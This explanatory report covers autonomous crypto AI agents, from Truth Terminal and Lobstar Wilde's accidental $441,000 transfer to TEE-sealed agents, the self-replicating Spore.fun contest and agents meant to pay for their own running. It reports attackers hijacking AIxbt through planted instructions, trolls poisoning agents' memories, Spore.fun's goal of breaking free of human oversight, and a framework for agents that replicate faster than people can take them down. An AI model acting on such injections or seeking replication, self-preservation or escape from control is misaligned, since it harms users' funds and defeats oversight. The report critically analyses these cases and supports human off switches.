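IQ.wiki describes the bot as running its account "without human involvement". ChainCatcher's more careful report on the Andreessen grant says that the model generated all the posts, but Ayrey reviewed them and released only some. This is compatible with Ayrey's insistence that the bot wrote its own tweets, since he was talking about who came up with the words.

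Choosing among a model's drafts can matter as much as writing them, though. Ayrey told Agnew that he would "select branches", have the model continue from the parts he found most interesting, and work towards something novel. If a model writes ten drafts and a person always picks the funniest, the account will be much funnier than the model's typical draft. It will also lack whatever that person considers too risky. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that he didn't let Truth Terminal tweet some things.

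The bot's endorsement of GOAT is the hardest case to judge. The Information reported that the bot promoted the coin without prompting from Ayrey, and Blockworks called this an "apparently independent choice". That is believable, because GOAT's holders were prompting the bot heavily themselves. But if Ayrey was still reviewing posts in October, as he had been in the summer, then he let the endorsement through. The model may have only been continuing a joke, but Ayrey could see that money was involved.

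Ayrey controlled the bot's money. "The wallet of truth_terminal is managed by me," he wrote that October. He promised to transfer it to a trust or something similar, and to leave its tokens alone until there was a transparent way of making decisions about them. Protos pointed out that he could also change the bot's code or shut it down whenever he liked. Truth Terminal was therefore only loosely a released agent. Its text greatly influenced strangers, but the model could reach its account and funds only through a human.

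Pandey's *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto* reports that Ayrey had concluded he was legally responsible for the wallet and the bot. In January 2025 he announced a foundation that would take over both and let the bot enter into contracts with the help of human custodians. The foundation could also hire staff, give grants and buy computer chips.

The first big decision was how to sell some Fartcoin. Selling a large holding on the open market would have pushed down the price, so Ayrey and a finance committee accepted a private offer from an anonymous buyer, who agreed not to resell in a way that would disturb the market. They completed the sale on January 21 and used part of the proceeds to buy more GOAT, ChainCatcher reported. Ayrey wanted a permanent council to follow, and hoped that the bot would one day be an independent entity. The project's roadmap still listed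 the "legal container" as unfinished when Solana Compass described it.

### ai16z, ElizaOS and Virtuals

Ayrey's result was an accident, but other people almost immediately set out to copy it. *Memes, Markets, and Machines* (2024) presents Zerebro, an agent that used the Infinite Backrooms as a theme for its posts. The paper cites the GOAT endorsement as proof that stories written by an AI can have "tangible economic impacts".

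ai16z, a pun on the name of Andreessen's firm, started in late 2024 as an investment fund with an AI agent as its figurehead. It was a DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, which is a pool of money whose members hold tokens and can vote on what happens to it. Its developers also built the ElizaOS toolkit, so other people could make agents of their own. In 2025 ai16z adopted the toolkit's name amid worries that people would confuse it with the real a16z, according to news reports cited in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026).

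Virtuals turned this arrangement into a service that lets users create an agent together with a token that other people can buy. Buyers generally need Virtuals' own token to pay for the agent's, so each popular agent also raises demand for Virtuals' token. AIxbt, the agent that an attacker tricked out of its ether, came from Virtuals.

Truth Terminal had been posting for almost four months before a stranger linked a coin to it. On the ai16z and Virtuals platforms, the coin could come first, and the agent's job was to attract attention to it. Both platforms' tokens peaked in early January 2025, with market values of roughly $2.5 billion for ai16z and $5 billion for Virtuals. By April, both had lost about 90% of that value.

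Agents could also handle money more directly by then. Marino and Juels mention x402, a payment standard that lets websites charge agents in stablecoins, and a similar system from a group of payment companies.

### Lobstar Wilde

In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, let an agent he named Lobstar Wilde spend money by itself. He described what happened in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash. For weeks he had kept the agent, which ran on OpenClaw, from talking to anyone but him. Then he got bored and gave it $50,000 in a crypto wallet, a Twitter account, and access to services for buying and selling tokens. He told it to be itself and have fun.

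Strangers soon created a memecoin in the agent's name, as they had for Truth Terminal. They sent the agent 5% of the tokens and arranged for its wallet to collect a fee on every trade. The agent had begun giving money to people who begged for it on Twitter. It would buy a few hundred dollars' worth of its own coin, send the tokens to the beggar and post a condescending remark. The posts attracted traders, whose fees went back into the wallet.

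One morning Pash found that the agent had been inactive for more than six hours. It had produced a tool call whose name exceeded the model provider's 200-character limit, so the provider rejected the request. The faulty call stayed in the prompt, so every later request failed too. OpenClaw can normally condense a long conversation, after having the agent save important facts to its files, but it could not do so here because condensing requires a working call to the model.

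Pash had to start a new session. The agent's files survived, including its soul document, so it still had its personality and tools, but it had never written down how many tokens it owned. Pash told it to catch up by reading its old conversations. From them it learned again that it tipped beggars, but not that it had the 5% allocation.

Soon afterwards, someone on Twitter asked for 4 SOL (about $320 in the Solana blockchain's cryptocurrency), supposedly to treat an uncle's tetanus. Lobstar Wilde bought about $300 worth of its coin and then checked its balance, which was 52 million tokens. It treated the whole balance as the tokens it had just bought and sent all of it, worth about $441,000.

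The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the transfer to a misreading of the request. Pash's account suggests instead that the agent understood the request well enough but was wrong about its own wallet. Accounts also differ on the intended amount. Marino and Juels give it as $100, while the agent posted that it had meant to send $4, perhaps confusing dollars with SOL.

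Pash blames the crash and the lost memory, and says he was running an old version of OpenClaw in which the bug hadn't been fixed. This explanation seems right but incomplete. $300 should have bought around 35,000 tokens, so the balance was about 1,500 times too large, and a person who had forgotten about the allocation might still have noticed that. A simple program that blocked any transfer above, say, $1,000 would also have stopped it, but Pash hadn't set one up. The public ledger confirms the transfer but not the reason for it, so the explanation depends on his word, though it is detailed and technically plausible.

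The recipient sold the tokens within about 15 minutes and got only around $40,000, according to SolanaFloor's *AI Agent Accidentally Gifts Entire $441K Memecoin Holdings*. There weren't enough buyers at the listed price. Truth Terminal's millions would have shrunk similarly if Ayrey had tried to sell everything at once, so his committee had looked for a private buyer.

Pash first suspected that someone had hacked the agent. After he worked out what had happened, he let it carry on. Its tweet about the mistake got about 600,000 views. People called it an idiot, and the attention brought in more trades and fees. Within an hour the coin's market value was higher than before the accident. The agent spent the rest of the day reading a medieval mystic and paying strangers $500 each for odd errands, such as sitting at the Lincoln Memorial for half an hour without a phone. By the evening its wallet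 held more than $300,000, six times what Pash had put in three days earlier.

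## Why did some builders lock themselves out of their own agents?

Andy Ayrey insisted that Truth Terminal wrote its own posts, but his followers had to take his word for it, because he had the password to the bot's X account and could have written any of them himself. In *Setting Your Pet Rock Free*, the AI company Nous Research calls this the "mechanical turk problem", after an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a man hidden inside.

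The team at Nous Research wanted an agent whose makers could prove that they had no way to speak for it. A promise to stay out of the account doesn't help much. The company points out that people can't deliberately forget a password they have seen, so outsiders can't tell a builder who never interferes from one who interferes discreetly. It compares watching a bot whose builder still knows the password to watching a tightrope walker on a safety rope.

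The problem is more serious when people send tokens to an agent's wallet, because a builder who has the key can take everything and blame the bot. Hu and colleagues interviewed people who build such agents, and one developer said traders trust the agents because "private keys are held by agents, not humans, so it won't be dumped", meaning sold all at once.

### What a sealed processor can prove

To lock themselves out, the builders ran the agent in a TEE, a sealed area of a processor. A program there can create a password or wallet key and use it without sending it outside, so the builder never learns it.

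Outsiders also need to know which program is running, since the builder might have installed one with a hidden way in. The processor provides evidence of this through remote attestation. It computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character, and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. If the builder has published the program, anyone can compute the published version's hash and compare the two. The program can also add a short message to the signed statement, such as the name of an X account it controls, which links the evidence to that account.

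Somebody still has to read the code, because a program that posts whatever its builder emails to it would also pass the comparison if the builder had published its code. Few of a bot's followers will read it, so most rely on the handful of programmers who do. The proof also shows only which program ran, not that its instructions are sensible or that the language model it uses gives correct answers.

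### The pet rock

On October 29, 2024, members of Nous Research and the blockchain research company Flashbots launched TEE_HEE, an agent that posted on X every 30 minutes and could send and receive ether. They jokingly referred to computer chips as a "pet rock" and "thinking sand".

The developers could easily lock themselves out of the wallet, because the key alone controls the money and the program could make the key itself. An X account is harder, because each feature for recovering a lost password gives the builder a way back in. The developers handed an existing account to the program, which replaced the passwords with its own and closed the other ways in. It issued the signed statement containing the account's name only after doing this.

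The seal covered the accounts, the wallet key, the agent's stored memories and its loop, but not the language model. TEE_HEE's program sent its prompts to OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to many models, and Nous Research acknowledged that it was trusting OpenRouter to handle them faithfully. In principle, someone there could have written the agent's posts.

The developers also locked themselves out for only seven days. After that, the program printed the passwords in its log so they could take back the account or give it to another AI. During the week they couldn't post as TEE_HEE, but they could still stop it by turning off the single machine it ran on.

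Phala, whose open-source software dstack sealed the agent, published a guide to the proof, which wasn't simple to check. Outsiders couldn't yet reliably rebuild an identical copy of the operating system from its source code, so they had to inspect the finished files. The agent's configuration file also contained private access keys for outside services, so Phala needed another cryptographic proof to show that the file named the right program without revealing the rest. People had supplied those keys and could presumably have cancelled them.

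Someone created a memecoin called TEE 34 minutes after the developers announced the agent, and the coin's nominal value reached $45 million within about a day. Phala wrote that the attestation made it easy to verify that the agent and the token had no link. This is only partly right. Anyone who reads the published code can see whether the program issues tokens, which would have been useful to know about Truth Terminal and GOAT. But the code doesn't show what the developers did with their own wallets. They stated that the experiment had no affiliation with any token, and the public had to take their word for it.

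### Agents that breed

Phala's founder, Marvin Tong, soon tried a much more ambitious project, Spore.fun. It opened on December 25, 2024, as a contest in which sealed agents had to earn their keep, reproduce or die. Its first rule was that "AI must be created by AI". Tong, posting as marvin_tong (2024), argued in *A self-replicating AI, will Spore.fun be the next Alpha?* that AI designed only by humans would inherit human limitations and had to break free of human oversight to become independent. He hoped that breeding agents would hasten artificial general intelligence. He also warned readers not to invest lightly and that the game wasn't designed to make them rich.

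An agent began by issuing its own memecoin on pump.fun, the site where GOAT had started, and advertising it on X. It used the proceeds to rent one of Phala's TEE servers. The agent could reproduce if the coin's total value reached $500,000, but had to destroy itself if that didn't happen within a set period, such as 14 days. Each agent was built with the ElizaOS toolkit and had a "genome", a file of settings such as how often to post. Its offspring received a copy with random changes to those settings.

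Chaffer, Cotlage and Goldston (2025) describe the rules slightly differently in *A hybrid marketplace of ideas*. They say that a successful parent had two children and that a dead agent's remaining assets went to its parent, while other sources say the assets went into a common treasury. They also report that holders of the parent's token voted on the children's characteristics and purpose, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that only AI may create AI.

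Most of what is known about the results comes from *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025). Hu and Rong study artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce the properties of living things in software. One of its old goals is open-ended evolution, which never stops producing new things. In the 1990s, programs in simulated worlds such as Tierra evolved parasites, and then parasites that lived off the parasites, but after a while nothing new appeared. One explanation is that a closed world offers a limited number of ways to survive. Spore.fun's agents ran on the open internet, where human traders and trolls kept changing the conditions, so Hu and Rong wanted to see whether evolution would go further there.

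The researchers collected 17,214 posts that the original Spore.fun agent made between January and April 2025, of which 946 were original posts and the rest replies. They also traced the agents' coins and payments in Solana's public records and interviewed two of the core developers for an hour each. This is good evidence of when agents appeared and what happened to their money, but weaker evidence of why, because the posts came from only one agent and many of the explanations came from developers with a stake in the project.

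The basic system worked. Agents issued coins, opened X accounts, posted memes and produced offspring when their coins reached the threshold. The original agent had two offspring, Adam and Eve. The third generation had six agents, the fourth had four and the fifth had one. By May 18, 2025, all 13 descendants had stopped running. The original agent was still running, its coin had a total value of $1.1 million, and its wallet held about $114,000.

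Hu and Rong accept that this wasn't open-ended evolution. Five generations is very few, and the agents had little to pass on. They all used the same language model, so they differed only in their settings and in what had happened to them since launch. The test of fitness was also crude. One developer recalled that the market was "so hot" that speculators bought Adam's and Eve's coins almost as soon as they existed, before either agent had done much to justify the demand. The slump in AI-agent tokens after early January 2025 may explain the later extinctions better than anything in the agents' genomes.

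### Snipers and trolls

The developers hadn't expected traders to exploit the agents' coin launches. A new coin on pump.fun starts out very cheap and gets more expensive as people buy it, so the first buyers get the best price. Payments on Solana are public, and traders known as snipers, many of them automated, watched the wallets that funded new launches. When a parent agent launched a child's coin, the snipers bought up the initial supply in the same batch of transactions. Ordinary buyers got nothing, and the child agent had no real market for its coin.

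According to Hu and Rong, snipers wiped out "Generation 1" in this way. They seem to be counting rounds of launches, since the first generation in the project's family tree is the original agent, which was the only one to survive.

The developers hastily wrote a defence that split the money across seven launches and kept the coin that snipers had affected least. Legitimate buyers complained because the other six coins were worthless. In the next version, the agent launched coins one at a time, watched who was buying, dropped any coin that looked suspicious, and published a coin's address only once the early purchases seemed genuine.

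Hu and Rong describe this as a rapid evolutionary arms race and compare it with Tierra. The comparison is misleading in one important way, since Tierra's programs acquired their defences through mutation and selection, while at Spore.fun people noticed the problem and rewrote the code. Hu and Rong recognize this elsewhere in the paper when they ask whether agents that need constant protection are evolving in the wild or in a "digital terrarium".

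Trolls also exploited the agent's memory. The agent stored every reply and mention it received, which influenced what it wrote later. People could get it to use an insulting phrase by repeating the phrase many times, a trick known as memory poisoning. In a more worrying case, one of the developers told Hu and colleagues, people spammed the agent with messages about "Betty's token" until it "believed it owned that token". An agent that is wrong about what it owns can make expensive mistakes, as Lobstar Wilde did.

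The TEE didn't protect Spore.fun's agents from trolls. It stopped the machine's owner from secretly editing an agent's memory, but the agents were designed to read what strangers wrote and remember it, so anyone with an X account could add to that memory without breaking in.

### Adam and Eve

Adam and Eve had identical code. When a developer proposed adding "community DNA" (traits suggested by people) to their offspring, Adam posted that he wanted "no human-interaction features" in his bloodline. Eve welcomed the idea. Tong then wrote a memo called "Adam left, Eve right" that gave each line its own rules. Adam's descendants would get no protection from snipers, in the hope of a few spectacular winners among many failures. Eve's would accept proposals from people, limit how much any one person could put in, and set aside fixed shares of their money for trading, running costs and payments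 to the parent.

Hu and Rong call the split the most revealing surprise of the experiment and attribute it to the two agents' different experiences on X. They caution that the posts came from a language model responding to its stored memories and don't show that either agent had intentions.

That may be right, but the evidence is weak. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two identical agents can give opposite answers to the same question even if their experiences were identical too. To tell whether experience or chance explains the difference, someone would have to ask each agent the question many times, or swap their memories and ask again. Hu and Rong had only one answer from each agent, and they acknowledge that nobody could reproduce the path that led to those answers.

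The timing is also doubtful. They credit the split to "two weeks of divergent social experience", but Adam and Eve had existed for less than a week when Tong's memo declared them founders of rival lines. X's post numbers encode the time of posting, and the memo's number dates it to December 31, 2024, six days after Spore.fun opened.

The agents expressed a difference of opinion in two posts, which would have had no consequences if Tong hadn't turned them into rules for the agents' descendants.

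### How independent were Spore.fun's agents?

According to Hu and Rong, the later generations of agents on Spore.fun wouldn't have survived without the sniper defences, so Phala's claim that agents there "evolve without human intervention" isn't accurate.

The developers also had a kill switch that, according to Hu and Rong, let them terminate any agent at will. The developer who spoke to Hu and colleagues described a narrower, automatic rule under which the TEE server stops running an agent whose market value has been falling for two weeks. The two descriptions don't necessarily conflict, but they imply very different amounts of power. If the developers can stop any agent at will, every agent runs only as long as they allow it to. Under an automatic rule, they choose the conditions in advance, and whether an agent keeps running then depends on the market.

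The same developer mentioned a system for managing the keys that authorize changes to a sealed agent. Builders can give this authority to one person, several people who must all sign, or a vote of token holders. This matters for any sealed agent because whoever holds the authority can replace its program without breaking the seal.

X also had power over the agents. Its limit of 2,400 posts a day per account wasn't much of a constraint, since the original agent averaged around 140, but its other rules were a bigger threat. Accounts that use X's developer tools must keep a verified phone number on file, and a policy from April 2025 bans "inauthentic accounts, behaviors, or content". X could therefore have suspended an agent at any time, however well Phala's hardware protected the password. An agent that depended on promoting a memecoin would then have had great trouble continuing to operate.

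The original agent seems to have faded away quietly. It has posted nothing on X since January 2026, according to Solana Compass' *SPORE (SPORE) Coin Price*. In late November 2026, its coin was worth about $60,000 in total, far below the $500,000 an agent needed to reproduce, and less than one cent's worth traded in a day. CoinMarketCap's *Spore.fun price* reports that the coin has fallen 99.92% since its peak on January 1, 2025, with a record low on November 21, 2026. More than 18,000 wallets still hold it.

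The program may still be running despite the silence, because an agent could lose access to X without shutting down. But an agent that neither posts nor attracts buyers has no obvious way to pay its rent. If the two-week rule applied to the original agent, it should have shut down long ago.

### How strong is the seal?

The hardware was less trustworthy than these builders had assumed. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, explains that attestation identifies the program and the type of processor but usually not who has the machine, so proof from a computer in a basement can look the same as proof from a guarded data centre.

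*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone with physical access to a server could forge the proof. This broke the guarantees for every application relying on dstack, the software that had sealed TEE_HEE. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) acknowledges the research and lists several recent generations of the company's server processors. The Ritual engineer reports that Intel doesn't consider the technology meant to prevent such physical attacks, and that a software update can't fix the weakness.

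Neither experiment is known to have suffered such an attack. But the seal was meant to remove the need to trust the builder, and a builder who owns the server would normally have physical access to it. The remedies under development would have a data-centre operator vouch for the machine's location, or accept only processors known to be in safe places. These would help a good deal, though they replace trust in the builder with trust in a company such as Google or Amazon. Asked whether people could trust a billion dollars to a decentralized network of TEEs, the Ritual engineer answered, "No, but I believe we can get there."

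### Sealing in the mistakes

Hu and colleagues argue that even a perfect seal would create a new problem. Builders seal an agent because they don't trust people, but the agent is a language model, which can make things up, misread a request or follow instructions planted by a stranger. A seal meant to keep out dishonest builders would also stop an honest one from fixing a mistake. One of their interviewees, a developer who works on blockchain risks, compared it to "putting nuclear codes in a vulnerable database". Another, who had created a social app, said that agents on it published things that broke the community's norms and that nobody could delete.

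Nik Pash never sealed Lobstar Wilde, the agent he operated. If he had locked himself out completely, he couldn't have restarted it when it jammed. Its tokens would have been stuck in the wallet, although that would also have prevented the accidental gift. And if a sealed agent had given the tokens away, nobody could have added a spending limit afterwards to prevent a repeat.

Some builders reply that people are the bigger risk. "AIs are not going to trick people like humans do," a developer at a cloud company told Hu and colleagues. This is too optimistic, since GPT-4 was already producing deceptive reasoning in tests in 2023. An agent can also lose its users' money without being dishonest. AIxbt lost its ether because it followed an attacker's instructions. The reply is stronger when it is only about builders stealing the funds, because a well-sealed wallet makes that much harder.

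The same developer argued that a language model's flexibility can be an advantage. An ordinary smart contract runs its code exactly as written, even in a situation its author never imagined, while a model can interpret a rule and adapt as a community's expectations change. That is a reason to use a model for some decisions, but it doesn't explain why nobody should be able to overrule it.

Other builders want to stay locked out of their agents but add safeguards. They suggest human "counselors" who can veto unusual or risky actions, or a group of people who must agree before anyone upgrades or freezes an agent. Hu and colleagues object that a kill switch defeats the purpose, because it leaves a person in control.

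Whether an off switch defeats the purpose of locking the builders out depends on why they were locked out. TEE_HEE's makers wanted to prove that they weren't writing its posts, and being able to unplug the machine didn't weaken that proof at all. Attestation can make a safeguard more credible, since anyone can read in the published code which powers the humans have kept. An off switch is a bigger problem when an agent holds other people's money, because a builder who can stop the agent can threaten to leave the funds stranded. But that is still better for the owners than a builder who can steal them. An off switch is incompatible only with an agent that nobody can stop, and neither the pet rock nor Spore.fun was one.

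Builders who do want a switch have a further technical problem. A TEE can prove that a program is running, but the developer at the cloud company said it is very difficult to prove that an agent has shut down for good and won't start again somewhere else.

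## Can a released agent pay for its own running?

Sealing an agent keeps its builder out, but somebody still has to pay for the server and the model. Spore.fun's agents relied on memecoins to cover these costs. In 2026 several people tried to get agents to earn their running costs through more ordinary work, such as writing, selling guides and freelancing.

### Four levels and two conditions

In April 2026, Qu and colleagues set out what an agent would need to support itself and described four levels of independence.

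| Level | What the agent can do | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks while a sponsor pays | The sponsor ends the program or withdraws its access |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold money and earn at least as much as it costs | Whoever controls its one host shuts it down, however rich it is |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Continue through copies of itself on other hosts | People remove copies faster than new ones appear |
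| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also change its own strategies, tools and code as conditions change | No single person or company can |

An agent reaches level 2 when it meets a break-even condition:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week. C_inf is the cost of inference, or running the model to get its replies. C_tool covers outside services, C_cloud covers rented computers and storage, and C_tx covers fees on cryptocurrency payments. C_retry is the money wasted on failures and repeated attempts.

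"Expected" here means the average over all the week's possible outcomes, and an agent that breaks even on average can still go broke. Suppose an agent costs $90 a week to run and has a one in ten chance each week of earning $1,000, but otherwise earns nothing. Its expected income is $100 a week, so it meets the condition. But if it starts with $300, it can pay for only three weeks, and it has a 73% chance of earning nothing in that time. Qu and colleagues therefore want an agent to keep reserves.

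Level 3 has a condition of its own:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

Here λ_spawn is the rate at which working copies of the agent appear, and λ_takedown is the rate at which people remove them. If an average of ten copies appear each week and hosting companies delete an average of eight, the number of copies tends to grow, but they could still all be removed by chance. If each copy is twice as likely to produce another copy as to be removed first, and the copies' fates are independent, a population that starts with one copy dies out half the time, and one that starts with ten dies out about once in a thousand times. In practice their fates probably wouldn't be independent, because if they all used one company's model, that company could stop them all at once.

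The two conditions are connected because copies cost money. An agent that only breaks even has nothing left to pay for a copy, and its developer may want some of any profit. Qu and colleagues expect that arrangements that pay the developer will appear before ones in which each copy keeps everything it earns.

They argue that the necessary parts already exist, but concede that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long. One difficulty is that people tend to report an agent's earnings but not its costs. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. That could be a profit or a loss, depending on what each post cost to write.

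### The Conway Automaton

On February 18, 2026, Conway Research founder Sigil Wen launched an open-source agent called the Automaton. He announced it on X as "the first AI that earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human", according to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*.

The front page of Conway Research's *Automaton* project defines the agent partly by the rule "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." A person writes the agent's first instruction, after which it is supposed to operate alone. It has a crypto wallet and rents its computer and models from Conway Cloud, a service Wen set up to sell to AI agents.

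The agent's balance determines how it runs. With plenty of credit, it uses one of the best available models and wakes often. When credit runs low, it switches to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops inessential tasks. Close to zero, it does little except look for income, and at zero it stops. This makes the money last longer, but an agent that couldn't earn enough with a good model then has to try with a worse one.

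An automaton can rewrite its own code while running. If it does well, it can launch a "child" with its own wallet and some starting money. It also has a constitution of three laws, which every child inherits. The first forbids harming or defrauding anyone, even to survive. The second allows the agent to earn money only through honest work that people choose to pay for, and the third forbids it to deny what it is. The software stops the agent from editing these laws, but a person can still change them in a copy of the program because it is open source.

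So the Automaton has machinery for all four levels. Whether it has ever earned its keep is another matter.

More than 18,000 agents registered within days, according to Nancy (2026) in *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course*, an article for the crypto news site PANews. Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected to the whole idea. The number is better evidence of curiosity than of survival, since an automaton can register without having earned anything.

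In an interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen said that to meet early demand he was buying server credits $1,000 at a time, that the agents were using them up within minutes, and that he had maxed out his personal credit cards. It isn't clear how much of this the agents paid back, but it sounds more like Wen was funding the agents than like they were paying for themselves.

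Wen was also vague about which agents were making money. The explanation in TBPN Digest is that an agent with a profitable approach on a prediction market wouldn't advertise it, just as a human trader wouldn't. Although that justifies keeping a strategy secret, it is a poor reason for not publishing the agents' total income, which would have supported the launch claim without revealing anyone's method.

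The few individual accounts are discouraging. *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real*, by the programmer vmxd, relates a user's report of running one agent for 14 days. vmxd doesn't name the software, but the slogan and features match the Automaton's. The agent completed 276 goals, spent $39.26 on inference (about 14 cents a goal) and earned nothing. It compiled lists of possible customers and wrote proposals nobody had requested, under goals with names like "Create live proposal batch #265". vmxd was impressed by the code but thought the builders had solved only spending, which was the easy half of the problem.

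Another agent, Fortune Cat, published an article after more than 230 hours on Conway Cloud (Tiphis, *Surviving as an AI Agent*). The article has a heading about revenue models "that actually work" but gives no revenue figure. The agent had about $7.61 in credits left and ended by asking readers for tips. It had also started 371 child agents, all of them dead. These were temporary workers for particular tasks, so their deaths don't show that a family of agents failed. Starting them doesn't show successful reproduction either, because level 3 requires copies that can carry on after the original has gone.

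Someone launched a memecoin called CONWAY, and speculators briefly pushed its market value above $11 million, Nancy reported. The coin's promoters claimed that part of its trading fees went to Wen. Even if that is true, the founder was making money from people betting on his idea, and no agent had to do anything useful to get it.

There is no good public evidence that any automaton has covered its costs. Some may have done so without anyone reporting it, and with thousands of attempts, it would be surprising if none had ever covered a week's costs by luck.

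### OpenLife and the $5 book

A Japanese research team ran a smaller experiment and documented it much better. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents built on OpenClaw that had no assigned task and were organized around staying alive. Each agent started with $600, and every model call reduced its balance. The researchers created accounts for the agents and repaired faults, but let them decide what to do each day.

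At first the agents did little except answer messages. In late April the researchers removed some of OpenClaw's standard instructions, which described the agent as a personal assistant and prohibited it from pursuing self-preservation or power. The researchers instead told the agents that they were artificial life. The agents then did far more without prompting, but the researchers made other changes around the same time and can't say how much the new instructions contributed.

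Despite the extra activity, no agent earned enough to keep running before its $600 ran out. From May 9, the researchers gave the agents what they called a basic income of $15 a day.

The best-known of the six is sami, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and posts about its finances. On its fourth day, sami reported that it had started 14 sessions. Each cost 73 cents before it did any work, because it keeps no memory between sessions and has to reread its files. The total was $10.22.

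It then looked for jobs, including on the NEAR AI Agent Market, a freelance site for AI agents. According to sami openlife's *Where Can an AI Agent Actually Earn Money in 2026?*, the site had 931 agents, 2,700 jobs and a total volume of $16,300. Shared equally, that would be about $17.50 per agent over the market's whole history, or slightly more than one day of sami's later allowance. The site rejected the agent's first proposal because its wallet wasn't ready to receive payment.

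*79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, a post by samiopenlife, lists what went wrong. Every bid on the NEAR market failed, and a second job site never produced any work. One publishing platform banned the account and another suspended it. The $50 came from building a bot for a client in the second week.

Around day 79, sami compiled some of its essays into a short book, *Living AI: 20 Essays*. On day 85, in mid-June, a stranger bought it for $5. Masumori and colleagues count this as the first income an OpenLife agent earned outside the tasks they assigned, so the earlier $50 presumably came from an assigned task.

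The researchers' allowance was funding sami when it made its sale, but the story was exaggerated as it spread. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* repeated a version from X in which five agents had died and sami had survived by freelancing and selling books, though the article warned readers to treat the details carefully. *The Agent in the Paper Is Not Me* (samiopenlife, 2026) shows that sami was still running in August, with three $5 volumes on offer.

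### What sami would need to earn

The published figures are good enough for a rough break-even calculation, covering the time from sami's launch to its first sale. It depends on several assumptions:

- sami used up its $600 by May 9 and received no other money before then.
- The sale took place on June 14, and sami spent its full $15 on each of the 37 days from May 9 to that date.
- The budget covered every cost in the break-even condition. It actually tracked model calls, so this treats the server and the researchers' labour as free.
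- The shop took no fee from the sale.

On these assumptions, sami cost $600 + (37 × $15) = $1,155. It earned $5, or 0.4% of that, or just under 5% if the $50 job is included. By the day it sold its one book, it would have needed to sell 231 copies to break even on books alone.

The $2,370 in sami's own post is about twice the result of this calculation. It is exactly 79 days at $30 a day, so it looks like a nominal daily budget multiplied out rather than a record of actual spending. If the figure is right, sami was even further from breaking even.

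From then on, sami needed to sell three books a day to cover its allowance of $15 a day. It had sold one in about six days, or 83 cents a day. At that pace, its running costs would have to fall by a factor of 18 for it to break even.

That is possible, because inference is getting cheaper quickly. But a single sale is very weak evidence of a sales rate. The agent still counted only one confirmed reader in *What Vol.2 Is* (samiopenlife), which announces a collection of essays from the 20 days after the sale. Cheaper models would also lower costs for every other agent that writes essays, without creating more buyers.

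Masumori and colleagues blame both the agents and their surroundings. Websites ask for phone numbers and use puzzles to keep bots out, so an agent has trouble opening the accounts it needs to do business. They also found that a model that competently solves a problem someone hands it is "markedly weaker" at finding problems whose solution would help it survive. This seems like the more important finding, because an agent with a good client is only doing ordinary automated work, whereas sami and the agent vmxd described had to find someone who wanted something.

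### Selling the experiment

Running Unattended is an attempt to build a whole business this way. An AI operator called Tally has $100 and 60 days to reach $10,000 in revenue, according to the project's *A business with nobody at the desk*. HustleGPT started with the same amount, but Tally carries out its own plans. A person set up the accounts, handed over a prepaid card and stepped back. The rules forbid spam, fake reviews and pretending that a human is in charge.

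Tally's product is a $39 guide to running an agent the way Tally runs. At the end of day 2, Tally had made no sales and spent nothing. The site had 24 visitors that day, and none signed up for the newsletter. Tally had found another AI that had been selling similar kits for about 200 days and still showed no revenue.

Two days are far too few to judge the business, but reaching the $10,000 target would take 257 sales, or more than four a day for the rest of the experiment. With 24 visitors a day, almost one in five would have to buy. Tally had run for two days without spending any of the $100, so that money can't have been paying for the model. Tally could therefore hit its target without anyone learning whether it had covered its running costs.

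Some operators have reported sales. *My AI Agent Finally Made Money* (agenthustler, 2026) describes a developer's agent that ran every two hours and built products. It made its first $6.74 after 41 days and more than 200 runs. In *30 days building with Clawdbot*, an operator reports working with an OpenClaw agent on more than a dozen projects. Together they made one sale, for $47, against monthly costs of $411.

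The most successful small case is an agent called Earendel. Its operator gave it $50 and the goal of buying its own computer, and it made $880.30 from 26 sales in seven days, according to *I gave my AI agent $50*. The operator then ordered a Mac Mini. If the report is accurate, Earendel earned far more in that week than a week of sami's allowance would have cost.

However, Earendel's paid product was priced at "$12+", so buyers could pay more, and one paid $185. If all 26 had paid the minimum, the agent would have made $312. At least $568 of its income, almost two thirds, therefore came from people paying more than they had to. Some may have thought the product was worth it, but many probably paid extra to help the agent buy its own body, which is closer to a donation.

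Even the minimum payments are hard to classify as payment for something useful or for novelty. Sami sells essays about being an AI agent, and Tally sells instructions for running one. Buyers may find these useful, but part of the attraction is that an agent made them, and that will weaken as more agents try the same thing. A bookkeeping agent wouldn't have this problem, because its customers would be paying to have their books kept.

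People publicize successes more readily than failures. An exception is the website build or die, which runs agents on a deposit until the money is gone. The site's list, *The Graveyard*, names 66 agents that stopped, some because their users ended them early. One had spent its 60 cycles writing the date to a file, reading it back and sleeping for five minutes.

### Freelance work

The evidence is better on whether agents can do work that clients would pay for. The Remote Labor Index, a test by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, gives agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. People then compare the results with what a paid professional delivered. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that an agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as the professional's.

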